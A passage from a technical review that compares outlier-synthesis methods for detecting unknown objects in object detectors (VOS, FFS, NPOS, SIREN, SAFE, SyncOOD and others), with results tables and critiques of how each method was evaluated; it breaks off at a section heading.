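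The outliers depend on the flow's weights, so L_reg changes the flow as well as the detector. Kumar and colleagues describe the two losses as adversarial, because L_nll draws the flow's samples towards known objects while L_reg pushes the outliers away from them. The flow is therefore not trained only to model the known features, and some of the benefit of FFS may come from the opposition between the losses instead of a better fit.

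### Outliers that fall inside another class

Kumar and colleagues mainly object that VOS checks each outlier against only one class. A point drawn from the car Gaussian may be unlikely for a car but likely for a truck, and training on it as an outlier would teach the detector to treat trucks as unknown. FFS fits one flow to all classes, so a feature with a low likelihood is unlikely for every known class.

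The objection matters only if classes lie close together. Under VOS's shared covariance, an outlier sampled from the car Gaussian is more likely to be a truck than a car if it lies past the midpoint between the two class means. If the fitted Gaussians are correct, this is true of about 18% of outliers when the means are 2 standard deviations apart, but 3% when they are 4 apart. Even an outlier just past the midpoint would be further from the truck mean than an ordinary truck.

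Real features don't follow the Gaussians exactly, so the question has to be tested by experiment. Kumar and colleagues added a filter to VOS that discards an outlier if it is more likely under another class's Gaussian than under the one it was sampled from. They trained detectors with a RegNetX-4.0GF backbone on Pascal VOC. All figures except the hours are percentages.

| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | Training hours |
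|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 48.22 | 52.74 | 89.04 | 85.97 | 2.43 |
| VOS with the filter | 45.59 | 47.96 | 89.40 | 87.19 | 7.38 |
| FFS | 44.15 | 45.08 | 89.71 | 88.29 | 2.18 |

The filter alone gives more than 60% of the improvement in FPR95 and just over half of that in AUROC. The flow lowers FPR95 by a further 1.4 points on MS-COCO and 2.9 on OpenImages. In Du and colleagues' experiments, VOS with this backbone had standard deviations of 1.1 and 1.6 points between runs, so these differences could be due to chance if each row is a single run. The experiment supports the objection about overlapping classes more than it supports the flow. The flow's clearest advantage over the filter is that training takes less than a third of the time.

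### FFS against VOS and STUD

The main comparisons are as follows. "VIS" stands for Youtube-VIS, and all figures except the hours are percentages.

| Training data | Unknown objects | Backbone | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | mAP | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | MS-COCO | RegNet | VOS | 47.77 | 89.00 | 51.5 | 2.43 |
| VOC | MS-COCO | RegNet | FFS | 44.15 | 89.71 | 51.8 | 2.18 |
| VOC | OpenImages | RegNet | VOS | 48.33 | 87.59 | 51.5 | 2.43 |
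| VOC | OpenImages | RegNet | FFS | 45.08 | 88.29 | 51.8 | 2.18 |
| VOC | MS-COCO | ResNet-50 | VOS | 49.67 | 88.43 | 48.9 | 2.37 |
| VOC | MS-COCO | ResNet-50 | FFS | 43.12 | 89.84 | 51.7 | not reported |
| BDD100K | nuImages | RegNet | STUD | 79.75 | 76.55 | 32.3 | 11 |
| BDD100K | nuImages | RegNet | FFS | 76.68 | 77.53 | 36.2 | 2.7 |
| VIS | MS-COCO | RegNet | STUD | 81.14 | 74.82 | 27.2 | 11.3 |
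| VIS | MS-COCO | RegNet | FFS | 83.06 | 76.37 | 27.6 | 8.2 |
| VIS | MS-COCO | ResNet-50 | STUD | 83.93 | 74.54 | 24.4 | 11.0 |
| VIS | MS-COCO | ResNet-50 | FFS | 81.90 | 76.35 | 25.1 | 8.2 |

FFS has the better AUROC in every pair, by 0.7 to 1.8 points. It usually has the better FPR95 too, but not on Youtube-VIS with RegNet. Kumar and colleagues report that FFS lowers the FPR95 of VOS by 7.58% on MS-COCO, a relative reduction equal to 3.62 percentage points.

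The ResNet-50 rows make FFS look somewhat better by comparison than it should, because the older methods do worse there than in their own papers. Du and colleagues reported an FPR95 of 47.53% for VOS on VOC, compared with 49.67% in these rows. For STUD on Youtube-VIS, they reported 79.82%, which is better than the 81.90% for FFS.

On BDD100K, FFS improves FPR95 by three points, which is about the standard deviation between STUD's runs on nuImages with ResNet-50. It also raises mAP from 32.3% to 36.2% in a quarter of the training time. Kumar and colleagues probably trained the detector itself differently, because an outlier loss is unlikely to improve the detection of ordinary cars and pedestrians this much. They took the figures for competing methods from the earlier papers and left out Gram matrices, which had a far lower FPR95 than FFS but a much worse AUROC. They did not run VOS on BDD100K,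 so these results don't show how all three methods rank on driving data.

### Placing outliers at the boundary

Taking the least likely of several draws gives little control over where an outlier lies. Kumar and colleagues therefore also tried moving each outlier o downhill in likelihood:

o ← o − τ × (gradient of log p at o)

The step size τ sets the distance moved at each step. The process stops when the average log-likelihood of the outliers is no higher than that of the least likely known object. This method is called projection sampling and was tested on VOC with MS-COCO.

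| Outliers | FPR95, τ = 1 (%) | FPR95, τ = 0.5 (%) | FPR95, τ = 0.1 (%) | AUROC, τ = 0.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.56 | 51.13 | 52.34 | 86.73 |
| 2 | 50.56 | 49.48 | 49.94 | 87.95 |
| 4 | 48.93 | 47.23 | 47.49 | 89.44 |
| 8 | 49.79 | 48.28 | 48.95 | 89.61 |
| 16 | 59.02 | 59.60 | 59.32 | 82.09 |
| 32 | 60.44 | 57.92 | 58.54 | 81.99 |
| 64 | 57.72 | 58.67 | 59.91 | 82.22 |

Four outliers and a step size of 0.5 gave the lowest FPR95. The step size matters little, but going from 8 outliers to 16 raises FPR95 by about ten points. Kumar and colleagues attribute this increase to the stopping rule, which controls only the average likelihood, so with many outliers some can remain among the known objects while others end up far away. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain why the increase is so sudden.

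The best result, 47.23%, is about three points worse than the result from taking the least likely draw, and almost the same as the result for VOS. Deliberately placing outliers near the boundary therefore gave no clear advantage over VOS, although researchers often justify outlier synthesis by saying that such outliers are the most useful.

The choice of flow made a similar difference. Glow had an FPR95 of 44.15% and RealNVP 45.76%, while NICE (48.23%) and GIN (48.31%) did no better than VOS. A possible reason is that NICE and GIN stretch space equally everywhere, so the least likely draw is the one with the longest latent vector. In 1,024 dimensions, the longest of 200 latent vectors has a length of about 34, compared with 32 for a typical one, so the selected draws lie in the same thin shell as in VOS. Glow and RealNVP stretch some regions more than others, so they can select features that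 are unusual in other ways.

Making Glow more flexible, with more than two coupling layers or more than 2,048 units in each layer of the small networks, gave worse results. Kumar and colleagues put this down to overfitting and harder training. They ran these tests on the same MS-COCO images as the main comparison, so the 44.15% partly reflects choosing the best settings for those images.

### An autoencoder that distorts known features

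Also in 2023, Wu and Deng, in *Discriminating Known from Unknown Objects via Structure-Enhanced Recurrent Variational AutoEncoder*, used a different kind of network to generate outliers. They objected that VOS needs many objects of each class to estimate its Gaussians.

A variational autoencoder has an encoder, which turns an input into a mean and a spread for each latent variable, and a decoder, which turns a random draw from that distribution back into something like the input. The conditional version also receives a label. Here, the encoder takes the feature grid of a whole training image with the label "known", and the decoder takes the latent draw with the label "unknown" and produces an artificial grid of the same size. The program cuts a patch from this grid at the position of each of the detector's proposals and uses it as an outlier.

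No training image shows what "unknown" should look like, so the network has to learn the label's meaning from its losses. One loss rewards differences between the artificial and original features, and between the detector's class predictions from them. A second loss, called cycle consistency, requires the network to recover the original grid from the artificial one when the label changes back to "known". Without this loss, the decoder could produce features unrelated to the image, and removing it raised FPR95 by about 3.8 points.

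Wu and Deng's total loss omits the term that normally keeps an autoencoder's latent samples close to a standard normal distribution, and their method never computes a likelihood. The method is therefore closer to a network that learns to distort known features than to a density model.

Their full method has two more parts, neither of which makes outliers. One is an edge filter that emphasises outlines in the backbone's features. The other is a second autoencoder that produces three altered versions of each object feature, and the classifier has to give them the same class probabilities as the original. These are the results for ResNet-50 detectors trained on BDD100K and tested on MS-COCO:

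| Method | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) | mAP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOS | 44.27 | 86.87 | 31.3 |
| Conditional autoencoder only | 39.06 | 87.83 | 31.3 |
| Full method | 32.23 | 90.69 | 31.5 |

On OpenImages, the full method reached an FPR95 of 21.81% and an AUROC of 93.55%, against 35.54% and 88.52% for VOS. But only the conditional autoencoder on its own can be compared fairly with VOS, because the other two parts might have helped VOS as well, and Wu and Deng did not test this. On MS-COCO, the autoencoder accounts for 5.2 points of the full method's 12-point reduction in FPR95, and it raises AUROC by one point, which is less than the variation between runs of VOS. The other two parts account for most of the improvement.

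On VOC, the full method lowered FPR95 by about five points with either source of unknown objects. Wu and Deng also report an AUROC of 81.45% for the Mahalanobis score on VOC, compared with 59.25% in the VOS paper. Their other baseline figures match that paper, and they don't explain the difference. If their figure is correct, the score's apparent failure on VOC was largely due to how Du and colleagues ran it.

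Later work used other models to generate outliers. *ALOOD* (2026), a paper on laser-scan detectors, cites a diffusion model that produces features close to the boundary of the known objects, and *LS-VOS*, which uses an autoencoder.

### Nearest neighbours instead of a density formula

Tao and colleagues' *Non-Parametric Outlier Synthesis* (NPOS) judges how unusual a known feature is by the distance to its k-th nearest neighbour among the stored features, without fitting a distribution. It selects the features with the largest distances, adds Gaussian noise to each several times, and keeps the noisy copies that lie furthest from the known features.

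For example, suppose the stored features are the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6, and k is 1. The nearest neighbour of each of the first three is 1 away, but the nearest neighbour of 6 is 4 away, so 6 is the boundary point. If the noise produces 5.2, 6.5 and 7.1, their distances to the nearest stored feature are 0.8, 0.5 and 1.1, so the program keeps 7.1. A Gaussian fitted to the same four numbers would have its mean at 2.25, where there are no features.

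*OVOR* (2024), which deals with classifiers that learn new classes over time, points out that some NPOS outliers may still lie among the training samples. The last step of NPOS picks the most distant copies, but even these may be close to known objects if all the candidates are.

Tao and colleagues tested NPOS on image classifiers, not object detectors. Their main experiments adapt CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, to 100 or 1,000 classes of ImageNet photographs. NPOS also uses its own classification loss, which pulls the features of each class towards a common direction. To separate the effect of this loss from that of the new outlier sampling method, they gave VOS the same loss and also ran NPOS with the ordinary one. The figures are averages over four sets of unfamiliar images.

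| Known classes | Method | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | VOS | 19.16 | 95.69 |
| 100 | NPOS with the ordinary loss | 17.94 | 95.75 |
| 100 | VOS with the NPOS loss | 15.08 | 96.77 |
| 100 | NPOS | 5.76 | 98.74 |
| 1,000 | VOS | 43.24 | 90.86 |
| 1,000 | VOS with the NPOS loss | 41.32 | 91.19 |
| 1,000 | NPOS | 37.93 | 91.22 |

With 100 classes and the new loss, nearest neighbours do much better than Gaussians. With the ordinary loss, NPOS is only slightly better than VOS, so the advantage depends on compact classes. With 1,000 classes, NPOS and the improved VOS have almost the same AUROC, but NPOS has a lower FPR95 on pictures of plants and textures and a higher FPR95 on both sets of scenes.

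A standard detector learns its features with the ordinary loss, so the small gain in the second row may be the best guide to what NPOS would achieve in such a detector.

### Gaussians fitted to text prompts

*Adaptive Prompt Learning via Gaussian Outlier Synthesis for Out-of-distribution Detection* (Zhang, She and Zhou, 2025) keeps the Gaussian but fits it to text descriptions of objects. Its method, APLGOS, starts from a template that pairs a question about what is at certain coordinates in the image with a class name as the answer. ChatGPT rewrites the template in many different ways, and a text encoder turns each version into a vector of 1,024 numbers. APLGOS fits a Gaussian to the vectors of each class, with a shared covariance, and uses the least likely samples as descriptions of unknown objects. It also samples outliers from the image features, as VOS does. The detector then learns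 to match known objects with their own descriptions and image outliers with the artificial descriptions, under the single label "background".

It is doubtful that an unlikely description represents an unknown object. All the descriptions of a car contain the word "car" and differ only in phrasing and coordinates, so the spread of their vectors reflects how a sentence about a car can be worded. An extreme sample may therefore be closer to an awkward sentence about a car than to a sentence about a moose.

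Zhang and colleagues reran VOS on the same backbones, which allows a fairer comparison than copying published figures. All figures are percentages.

| Training data | Backbone | Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, OpenImages | mAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | ResNet-50 | VOS | 48.28 | 52.14 | 87.65 | 85.3 | 47.8 |
| VOC | ResNet-50 | APLGOS | 47.16 | 49.66 | 87.89 | 85.91 | 48.8 |
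| VOC | RegNet | VOS | 50.53 | 50.27 | 88.10 | 87.08 | 49.1 |
| VOC | RegNet | APLGOS | 45.96 | 47.10 | 89.19 | 88.49 | 49.4 |
| BDD100K | ResNet-50 | VOS | 46.97 | 31.25 | 84.97 | 89.82 | 35.7 |
| BDD100K | ResNet-50 | APLGOS | 41.10 | 23.30 | 87.36 | 92.87 | 35.8 |
| BDD100K | RegNet | VOS | 42.82 | 27.55 | 86.36 | 92.11 | 37.0 |
| BDD100K | RegNet | APLGOS | 39.48 | 19.79 | 87.47 | 93.59 | 37.6 |

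APLGOS beats the rerun of VOS in every comparison, most clearly on BDD100K with OpenImages. But Du and colleagues' own run of VOS on BDD100K with RegNet had an FPR95 of 36.61% and an AUROC of 89.08% on MS-COCO, both better than APLGOS's results. The mAP of VOS on BDD100K was also more than four points higher in the rerun than in the published figures, so training details unrelated to outliers clearly affect these results.

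The improvement also depends on a narrow range of settings. Before computing the covariance of the descriptions, the program adds a noise matrix that it adjusts during training. The results for different strengths of this noise on VOC with RegNet and MS-COCO were as follows.

| Noise strength | FPR95 (%) | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51.63 | 87.86 |
| 0.5 | 51.90 | 87.55 |
| 1.0 | 45.96 | 89.19 |
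| 1.5 | 55.88 | 86.29 |
| 2.0 | 55.92 | 86.75 |

APLGOS does worse than the rerun of VOS (FPR95 50.53%, AUROC 88.10%) at every noise strength except 1.0. Fitting a Gaussian to the descriptions therefore brought no benefit without the noise. Zhang and colleagues ran this test on the same images as the main results, so part of the reported improvement on VOC probably comes from tuning.

### Clusters without labels, and a flow in the same detector

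Fitting a Gaussian to each class requires class labels. Isaac-Medina, Gaus and colleagues removed this requirement in *Towards Open-World Object-based Anomaly Detection via Self-Supervised Outlier Synthesis* (2024) because they wanted a detector that also finds unknown objects. They started from an object localisation network, which learns from labelled boxes to predict how well a box fits an object. It does not learn to classify unlabelled regions as background, so it is less likely to miss an unlabelled animal or billboard.

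Before each pass through the training data, their program groups the features of the labelled boxes with k-means, a standard clustering method, and uses the cluster numbers in place of class names. A small classifier learns to predict the cluster. The rest follows VOS, with one Gaussian per cluster and a shared covariance. A cluster can be narrower than a class. For example, people seen from the front and from the side might form two clusters, and each would probably fit a Gaussian better than all people together. More clusters generally improved the results, but not on a dataset with only three similar known classes.

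Isaac-Medina and colleagues also built a version with a flow in place of the Gaussians, which allows a direct comparison of the two within one detector. They measured average recall, the share of labelled unknown objects that the detector both boxes accurately and flags as unknown, averaged over several overlap thresholds. Higher is better, and unlike FPR95, average recall counts objects that never get a box as misses. The last three datasets in the table are two sets of baggage X-rays, where the unknown objects are firearms, and one set of thermal images, where they are vehicles. All figures are percentages, with up to 100 detections per image.

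| Training data | VOS | FFS | Clusters, Gaussian | Clusters, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | 20.6 | 19.6 | 14.8 | 17.8 |
| BDD100K | 9.9 | 10.3 | 3.5 | 15.9 |
| SIXray10 (X-ray) | 0.1 | 0.8 | 35.3 | 35.6 |
| DBF6 (X-ray) | 32.8 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 46.3 |
| LTD (thermal) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 12.8 |

When trained on BDD100K, VOS and FFS find and flag only about a tenth of the unknown objects. On VOC, FFS finds and flags slightly fewer than VOS, even though it has a better FPR95 there and uses a stronger backbone in this comparison.

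The 5.4-point improvement on BDD100K highlighted in the abstract comes from the version of the cluster method that uses the flow. With Gaussians, the same detector does much worse than VOS and flags only 1.4% of large unknown objects. The class-free detectors also find fewer known objects on BDD100K, with an average recall of 44% to 46%, against 52% for VOS. On the thermal images, average recall falls from 52.5% to less than 20%.

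Replacing the Gaussians with a flow in the class-free detector improves results greatly on BDD100K and slightly on VOC, makes almost no difference on SIXray10, and worsens results on the other two datasets. Isaac-Medina and colleagues note that the unknown objects in those two are very different from the known classes. They suggest that detecting such objects may depend more on low-level visual features, whereas a flow relies on high-level ones. They report no standard deviations.

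These mixed results, and the small difference between FFS and VOS with the filter, give little reason to think that a better density model reliably improves the detection of unknown objects. Even a flow that matched the known features perfectly would not produce useful outliers, because the least likely of 200 samples would be no more unusual than the most unusual of 200 real cars and pedestrians. Training the detector to reject that sample would train it to reject real known objects. Useful outliers therefore have to come from errors in the model or from a loss that pushes them away from the known features, as in FFS and in Wu and Deng's autoencoder.

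## Shaped features, perturbed images and painted objects (2022–2025)

Flows and autoencoders still generated outliers from the detector's features, but four other methods tested against VOS on its own benchmark did not. *SIREN* (Du, Gozum and colleagues, 2022) trained the detector to gather the features of each class around one direction, without using any outliers. *SAFE* (Wilson, Fischer and colleagues, 2022) left the detector unchanged and trained a small separate classifier on slightly altered training images. *Can OOD Object Detectors Learn from Foundation Models?* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SyncOOD, which trained a similar classifier on new objects that an image generator had painted into training images. *Dream-Box* (Isaac-Medina and Breckon, 2025) also painted outliers, but retrained the detector on them.

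The next two tables cover Faster R-CNN detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone. "Nearest neighbours" is a score for a plain detector: the distance from an object feature to the k-th closest feature stored from training. All figures are percentages. These are the results for VOC:

| Method | What it trains | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
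| Energy score | nothing extra | 56.89 | 58.69 | 83.69 | 82.98 |
| Nearest neighbours | nothing extra | 54.50 | 55.73 | 86.07 | 85.08 |
| VOS | detector | 47.53 | 51.33 | 88.70 | 85.23 |
| SIREN, density score | detector | 64.68 | 68.53 | 85.36 | 82.78 |
| SIREN, nearest neighbours | detector | 47.45 | 50.38 | 89.67 | 88.80 |
| SAFE | small classifier | 47.40 | 20.06 | 80.30 | 92.28 |
| SyncOOD | small classifier | 36.44 | 13.34 | 86.52 | 95.37 |
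| SyncOOD on a VOS detector | both | 34.97 | 11.25 | 87.90 | 96.96 |
| Dream-Box, written prompts | detector | 59.37 | not reported | 80.43 | not reported |
| Dream-Box, noisy prompts | detector | 65.03 | not reported | 79.27 | not reported |

And these are the results for BDD100K, on which neither SIREN (with this detector) nor Dream-Box has published figures:

| Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, OpenImages |
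|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy score | 60.06 | 54.97 | 77.48 | 79.60 |
| Nearest neighbours | 47.28 | 44.50 | 87.45 | 88.37 |
| VOS | 44.27 | 35.54 | 86.87 | 88.52 |
| SAFE | 32.56 | 16.04 | 88.96 | 94.64 |
| SyncOOD | 22.67 | 12.96 | 95.44 | 96.26 |
| SyncOOD on a VOS detector | 23.09 | 14.12 | 94.32 | 96.41 |

On BDD100K, SAFE and SyncOOD beat VOS on every measure without retraining the detector, and their FPR95 is 12 to 23 points lower. On VOC, their FPR95 is more than 30 points lower than that of VOS when the unknown objects come from OpenImages, but VOS has a better AUROC than either when they come from MS-COCO.

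### Clustering features on a sphere

SIREN adds a small network, the projection head, that reduces each object feature to a short vector r and scales it to length 1. In the main experiments, r has 16 numbers for VOC and 64 for BDD100K. All such vectors lie on a sphere, so only their direction can distinguish them. Each known class c has a mean direction μ_c, which the program updates as a running average over the objects of the class, and a density

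p_c(r) = Z(κ_c) exp(κ_c μ_cᵀr)

This is the von Mises–Fisher distribution, which plays the role of a Gaussian on a sphere. The product μ_cᵀr is the cosine of the angle between the object and the class direction. The number κ_c, which the detector learns for each class, sets how tightly the class clusters, and Z makes the density integrate to 1. There is no covariance matrix to estimate. The training loss, which the program adds to the detector's usual losses with a weight of 1.5, is the average over known objects of

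−log [p_y(r) / Σ_j p_j(r)]

where y is the object's true class. It pulls each object towards its own class direction and away from the others.

Suppose the car and truck directions are 70° apart and κ is 10 for both. An ordinary car lies 20° from the car direction, so its exponent is 10 × cos 20°, or 9.4. An unknown object lies 80° from the car direction, on the side away from the trucks, which puts it 150° from the truck direction. Its exponents are 1.7 for car and −8.7 for truck. Comparing the two classes gives "car" a probability of over 99.99%, but the object's density under the car distribution is about 2,000 times lower than the ordinary car's. SIREN can therefore flag the object because even its largest class density is low. Alternatively, it can ignore the fitted densities and use the distance to the tenth-nearest training vector.

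On VOC, the nearest-neighbour version has nearly the same FPR95 as VOS. Its AUROC is one point higher on MS-COCO, which is within the variation between runs of VOS, and 3.6 points higher on OpenImages, which exceeds that variation. Du and colleagues report a training time of 2.1 hours, the same as for a plain detector, compared with 4.3 hours for VOS. Shaping the features directly can thus match virtual outliers on VOC in about half the training time.

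The density score does much worse, with an FPR95 eight to ten points higher than the plain energy score's. The loss encourages the features to follow the distribution but doesn't guarantee it. As with the Mahalanobis score on VOC, a formula fitted to each class described the known objects less well than stored examples did.

### VOS on a transformer detector

Du and colleagues designed SIREN partly for Deformable-DETR, a transformer-based detector with no region proposal network. The detector starts from a fixed number of learned queries, 300 in these experiments, and turns each into a possible box. It has a separate yes-or-no output for each class instead of a softmax, so the usual softmax and energy scores don't apply directly. Wilson and colleagues later ran SAFE on the same kind of detector.

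| Training data | Method | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | AUROC, MS-COCO | AUROC, OpenImages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC | Nearest neighbours | 91.80 | 91.36 | 62.15 | 59.64 |
| VOC | VOS | 97.46 | 97.07 | 54.40 | 52.77 |
| VOC | SIREN, nearest neighbours | 64.77 | 65.99 | 78.23 | 74.93 |
| VOC | SAFE | 48.88 | 8.99 | 78.88 | 96.73 |
| BDD100K | Nearest neighbours | 64.75 | 61.13 | 80.90 | 79.64 |
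| BDD100K | VOS | 76.44 | 72.58 | 77.33 | 76.62 |
| BDD100K | SIREN, nearest neighbours | 53.97 | 47.28 | 86.56 | 89.00 |
| BDD100K | SAFE | 39.18 | 21.10 | 85.95 | 94.31 |

VOS is hardly better than chance on VOC, and on BDD100K it does worse than a nearest-neighbour score on a plain detector. Du and colleagues, two of whom also worked on VOS, attribute this to the features of Deformable-DETR, which form irregular shapes that no Gaussian fits. The Mahalanobis score's AUROC of about 50% on VOC is consistent with this explanation. But the nearest-neighbour score assumes no particular shape and reaches only 62%, so these features separate known from unknown objects poorly regardless of the distribution fitted to them.

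The test also put VOS at a disadvantage. According to its appendix, *SIREN* kept the settings from the original VOS paper and used the virtual outliers as negative examples in the classification loss. That seems to leave out the energy-based loss, and changing the loss on Faster R-CNN had already raised VOS's FPR95 by up to 18 points. The result shows that VOS does not transfer to a new detector without further work, but leaves open whether some version of it could.

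SIREN's own settings are less of a worry. The appendix describes tuning them on VOC images with speckle noise, as for VOS, and the chosen loss weight, vector length and number of neighbours had the best AUROC on those images. The same settings were also best when the main paper repeated the comparisons on MS-COCO. AUROC stayed between 75.9% and 78.2% for all six loss weights, so tuning the weight on the test images could have added at most about 2.3 points.

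### Scoring an untouched detector

The nearest-neighbour score is a useful check on VOS because it needs no outliers and no retraining. On BDD100K, its AUROC is almost the same as that of VOS (87.45% against 86.87% on MS-COCO, and 88.37% against 88.52% on OpenImages). VOS has a lower FPR95, by three points on MS-COCO and nine on OpenImages. Wilson and colleagues chose the layer for nearest neighbours by its results, which favours the method slightly. Even so, using a better score on the same detector seems to give much of the improvement that VOS makes over the energy score on driving data. However, the car has to store training features and search them for every detection.

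SAFE also keeps the detector fixed but reads different layers. VOS and nearest neighbours use the object feature just before classification, by which point the network may have discarded whatever made the object unusual. SAFE takes its features from four layers of the backbone. Each combines two properties:

- A residual connection, which carries a layer's input past the next few layers and adds it back in. Earlier work on image classifiers found that this helps different inputs stay different.
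- Batch normalisation, which subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both recorded on the training data. If a channel had a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5 in training, and an unfamiliar object produces a value of 4, the normalised value is 4, far outside the usual range.

For each detected box, the program crops the four feature grids, pools each crop to one number per channel and joins the results. With a standard ResNet-50, this gives 3,840 numbers. A three-layer classifier then estimates whether they came from a known object.

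The classifier needs examples of both kinds, and SAFE makes the second kind from the training images themselves. It uses the fast gradient sign method, a standard way of fooling neural networks:

x′ = x + ε × sign(gradient of the detector's loss at x)

The program shifts every pixel value by ε in whichever direction increases the loss. With ε = 8, a value of 120 becomes 112 or 128, and the perturbed image looks the same as the clean one to a person. The program takes the boxes from the clean image, extracts features at the same places in both versions, and trains the classifier for five epochs to tell the clean features from the perturbed ones.

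The classifier never has an unknown object to learn from, because a perturbed car is still a car. The perturbation needn't be adversarial. When Wilson and colleagues replaced it with uniform noise in their supplement, FPR95 on BDD100K rose only from 32.56% to 35.60% with MS-COCO and from 16.04% to 19.58% with OpenImages. The classifier still rejected unknown objects far better than VOS on both datasets, though it had been trained only to detect faint noise in pictures of known objects such as cars and pedestrians.

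VOS, trained on VOC, has a similar FPR95 on MS-COCO (48%) and OpenImages (51%), but SAFE's falls from 47% on MS-COCO to 20% on OpenImages, and from 49% to 9% with Deformable-DETR. I think differences in sharpness, compression or processing between the photo collections probably explain the drop, since SAFE's classifier has learned to respond to small changes in pixel values. The objects in OpenImages seem unlikely to be so much stranger than those in MS-COCO. Running SAFE on OpenImages pictures of cars and people would test this explanation. If it rejected those as well, it would be recognising the collection rather than the objects.

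The MS-COCO results on VOC also suggest that SAFE responds to something narrower than unfamiliarity. SAFE and VOS have the same FPR95, but SAFE's AUROC is eight points lower, below even the energy score's. The two methods must therefore differ mainly in how they score the unknown objects they accept. Because a rejected unknown object scores below at least 95% of known ones, the FPR95 and AUROC together imply that SAFE ranks a random known detection above a random accepted unknown one only about 58% to 64% of the time, against 76% to 82% for VOS. SAFE thus scores the half of unknown detections that it accepts almost like known objects.

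The choice of layers has good support, though not quite as much as Wilson and colleagues claim. On VOC, sixteen random layers that excluded the chosen four had an AUROC of 73.02% with OpenImages, compared with 92.28% for SAFE. Using all 60 layers gave 89.88%, and on MS-COCO it beat SAFE by one point. The four layers are an efficient and effective selection, but the other layers also contain relevant information.

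Wilson and colleagues varied ε on the benchmark's own OOD images, and their supplement calls 8 the "optimum value found" for ResNet-50. They used 1 for RegNetX-4.0GF. Tuning on the test images makes SAFE's headline figures somewhat too favourable, but it doesn't explain the lead on BDD100K, where SAFE beats VOS with any ε from 1 to 20. A difference in backbone doesn't explain the lead either, because with RegNetX-4.0GF for both methods, SAFE has an FPR95 of 21.69% on MS-COCO and 13.98% on OpenImages, against 36.61% and 27.24% for VOS.

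Wilson and colleagues' standard deviations come from five random starts of the small classifier, apparently all on the same detector. Results also depend on the detector, as FPR95 rose to 50.86% on MS-COCO and 23.60% on OpenImages when Liu and colleagues ran SAFE on their own detector trained on VOC.

### Painting new objects into training images

SyncOOD keeps SAFE's design, with a fixed detector, features from several layers and a three-layer classifier, but replaces the perturbed images with pictures of new objects. The program makes them as follows:

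1. GPT-4, a language model, receives the list of known classes and suggests objects of similar size and use that are not on it. For "person", the prompt gives "mannequin", "sculpture" and "puppet" among its examples.
2. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, paints one of these objects over a labelled object in a training image and leaves the rest of the scene alone.
3. SAM, a model that outlines objects, finds the new object's edges. The program draws a tighter box and drops the image if this box overlaps too little with the old one.
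4. The program compares the detector's features for the new object and the one it replaced, and keeps the pair only if their similarity falls in a middle range. Very similar features often mean that the painting failed, and very different ones that the image is distorted.

SyncOOD and SAFE share so much that the run of SAFE on Liu and colleagues' own detector comes closest to a controlled test of realistic outliers. SyncOOD's painted objects lowered FPR95 from 50.86% to 36.44% on MS-COCO and from 23.60% to 13.34% on OpenImages, and raised AUROC by 8.4 and 4.0 points respectively. SyncOOD needed only about 4,000 edited images, with one outlier from each, while SAFE used about 16,000 images and more than 100,000 outlier features. The number of edited images hardly mattered, as FPR95 on MS-COCO was 37.82% with 2,000 images and 36.70% with 14,000.

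A realistic picture was not enough by itself. Liu and colleagues tried several simpler versions on VOC:

| Outliers | FPR95, MS-COCO (%) | FPR95, OpenImages (%) | AUROC, MS-COCO (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New objects in pictures of their own | 51.99 | 20.70 | 81.48 |
| Whole edited scenes, without boxes | 48.01 | 18.61 | 82.38 |
| Painted objects, old boxes | 39.55 | 13.72 | 85.94 |
| Painted objects, no similarity filter | 39.29 | 13.68 | 85.46 |
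| Full SyncOOD | 36.44 | 13.34 | 86.52 |

Generated pictures of single objects did about as well as SAFE's perturbed images. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the unknown objects having their own backgrounds, which let the classifier tell them apart without learning much about the objects themselves. They also found that repainting part of the background outside an object's bounding box noticeably changed the features inside it. Placing the unknown object in an ordinary training scene removes this shortcut, but this isn't possible with a virtual outlier because it has no scene.

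Because all the outliers have passed through Stable Diffusion and none of the known objects have, the classifier could take a shortcut by learning to recognise traces of the generator. Painting a new car over an old one and labelling it as known would control for this, but the published comparisons don't include this test. When trained on VOC, SyncOOD still performs much better on OpenImages than on MS-COCO, as SAFE does.

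Dream-Box uses the same kind of generator with far less success. Isaac-Medina and Breckon sampled 5,000 VOC images and painted over every labelled object larger than 2,000 pixels. In one version, they used 20 written prompts that describe the known class with impossible properties, such as being solid and liquid at once. In the other, they added random noise to the text vector of the class name. The detector then trains on the painted objects with an energy score and small network much like those of VOS. The region proposal network learns to propose the painted objects, which addresses the missed objects that virtual outliers can't help with. The class and box layers don't train on the painted objects.

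Both versions have a worse FPR95 and AUROC than the energy score with no outliers. The noisy version is worse even though Isaac-Medina and Breckon picked the best of five noise levels on the MS-COCO test images. Their VOS row matches the figures for the stronger RegNet backbone, while Dream-Box uses ResNet-50, but the ResNet-50 figures for VOS are almost the same. They took the energy score's figures from earlier work with different training software, so part of Dream-Box's deficit could come from the detector. They also didn't measure how many unknown objects got a box, which is where training the proposal network should help most.

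Some of the painted outliers were also poor examples. Isaac-Medina and Breckon show a dog that vanished and a bus that still looked like a bus. Training on outliers like the bus teaches the detector to reject buses. SyncOOD prompts for a different object by name and then filters the results, which should avoid many of these errors.

The difference in classifier inputs may matter more. SyncOOD's classifier takes thousands of numbers from several layers, whereas the head in Dream-Box, like the one in VOS, takes a single energy value per object. Nobody seems to have trained both kinds of classifier on the same painted objects, so the effect of the images can't be separated from the effect of the inputs.

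### What virtual outliers add, and what the alternatives cost

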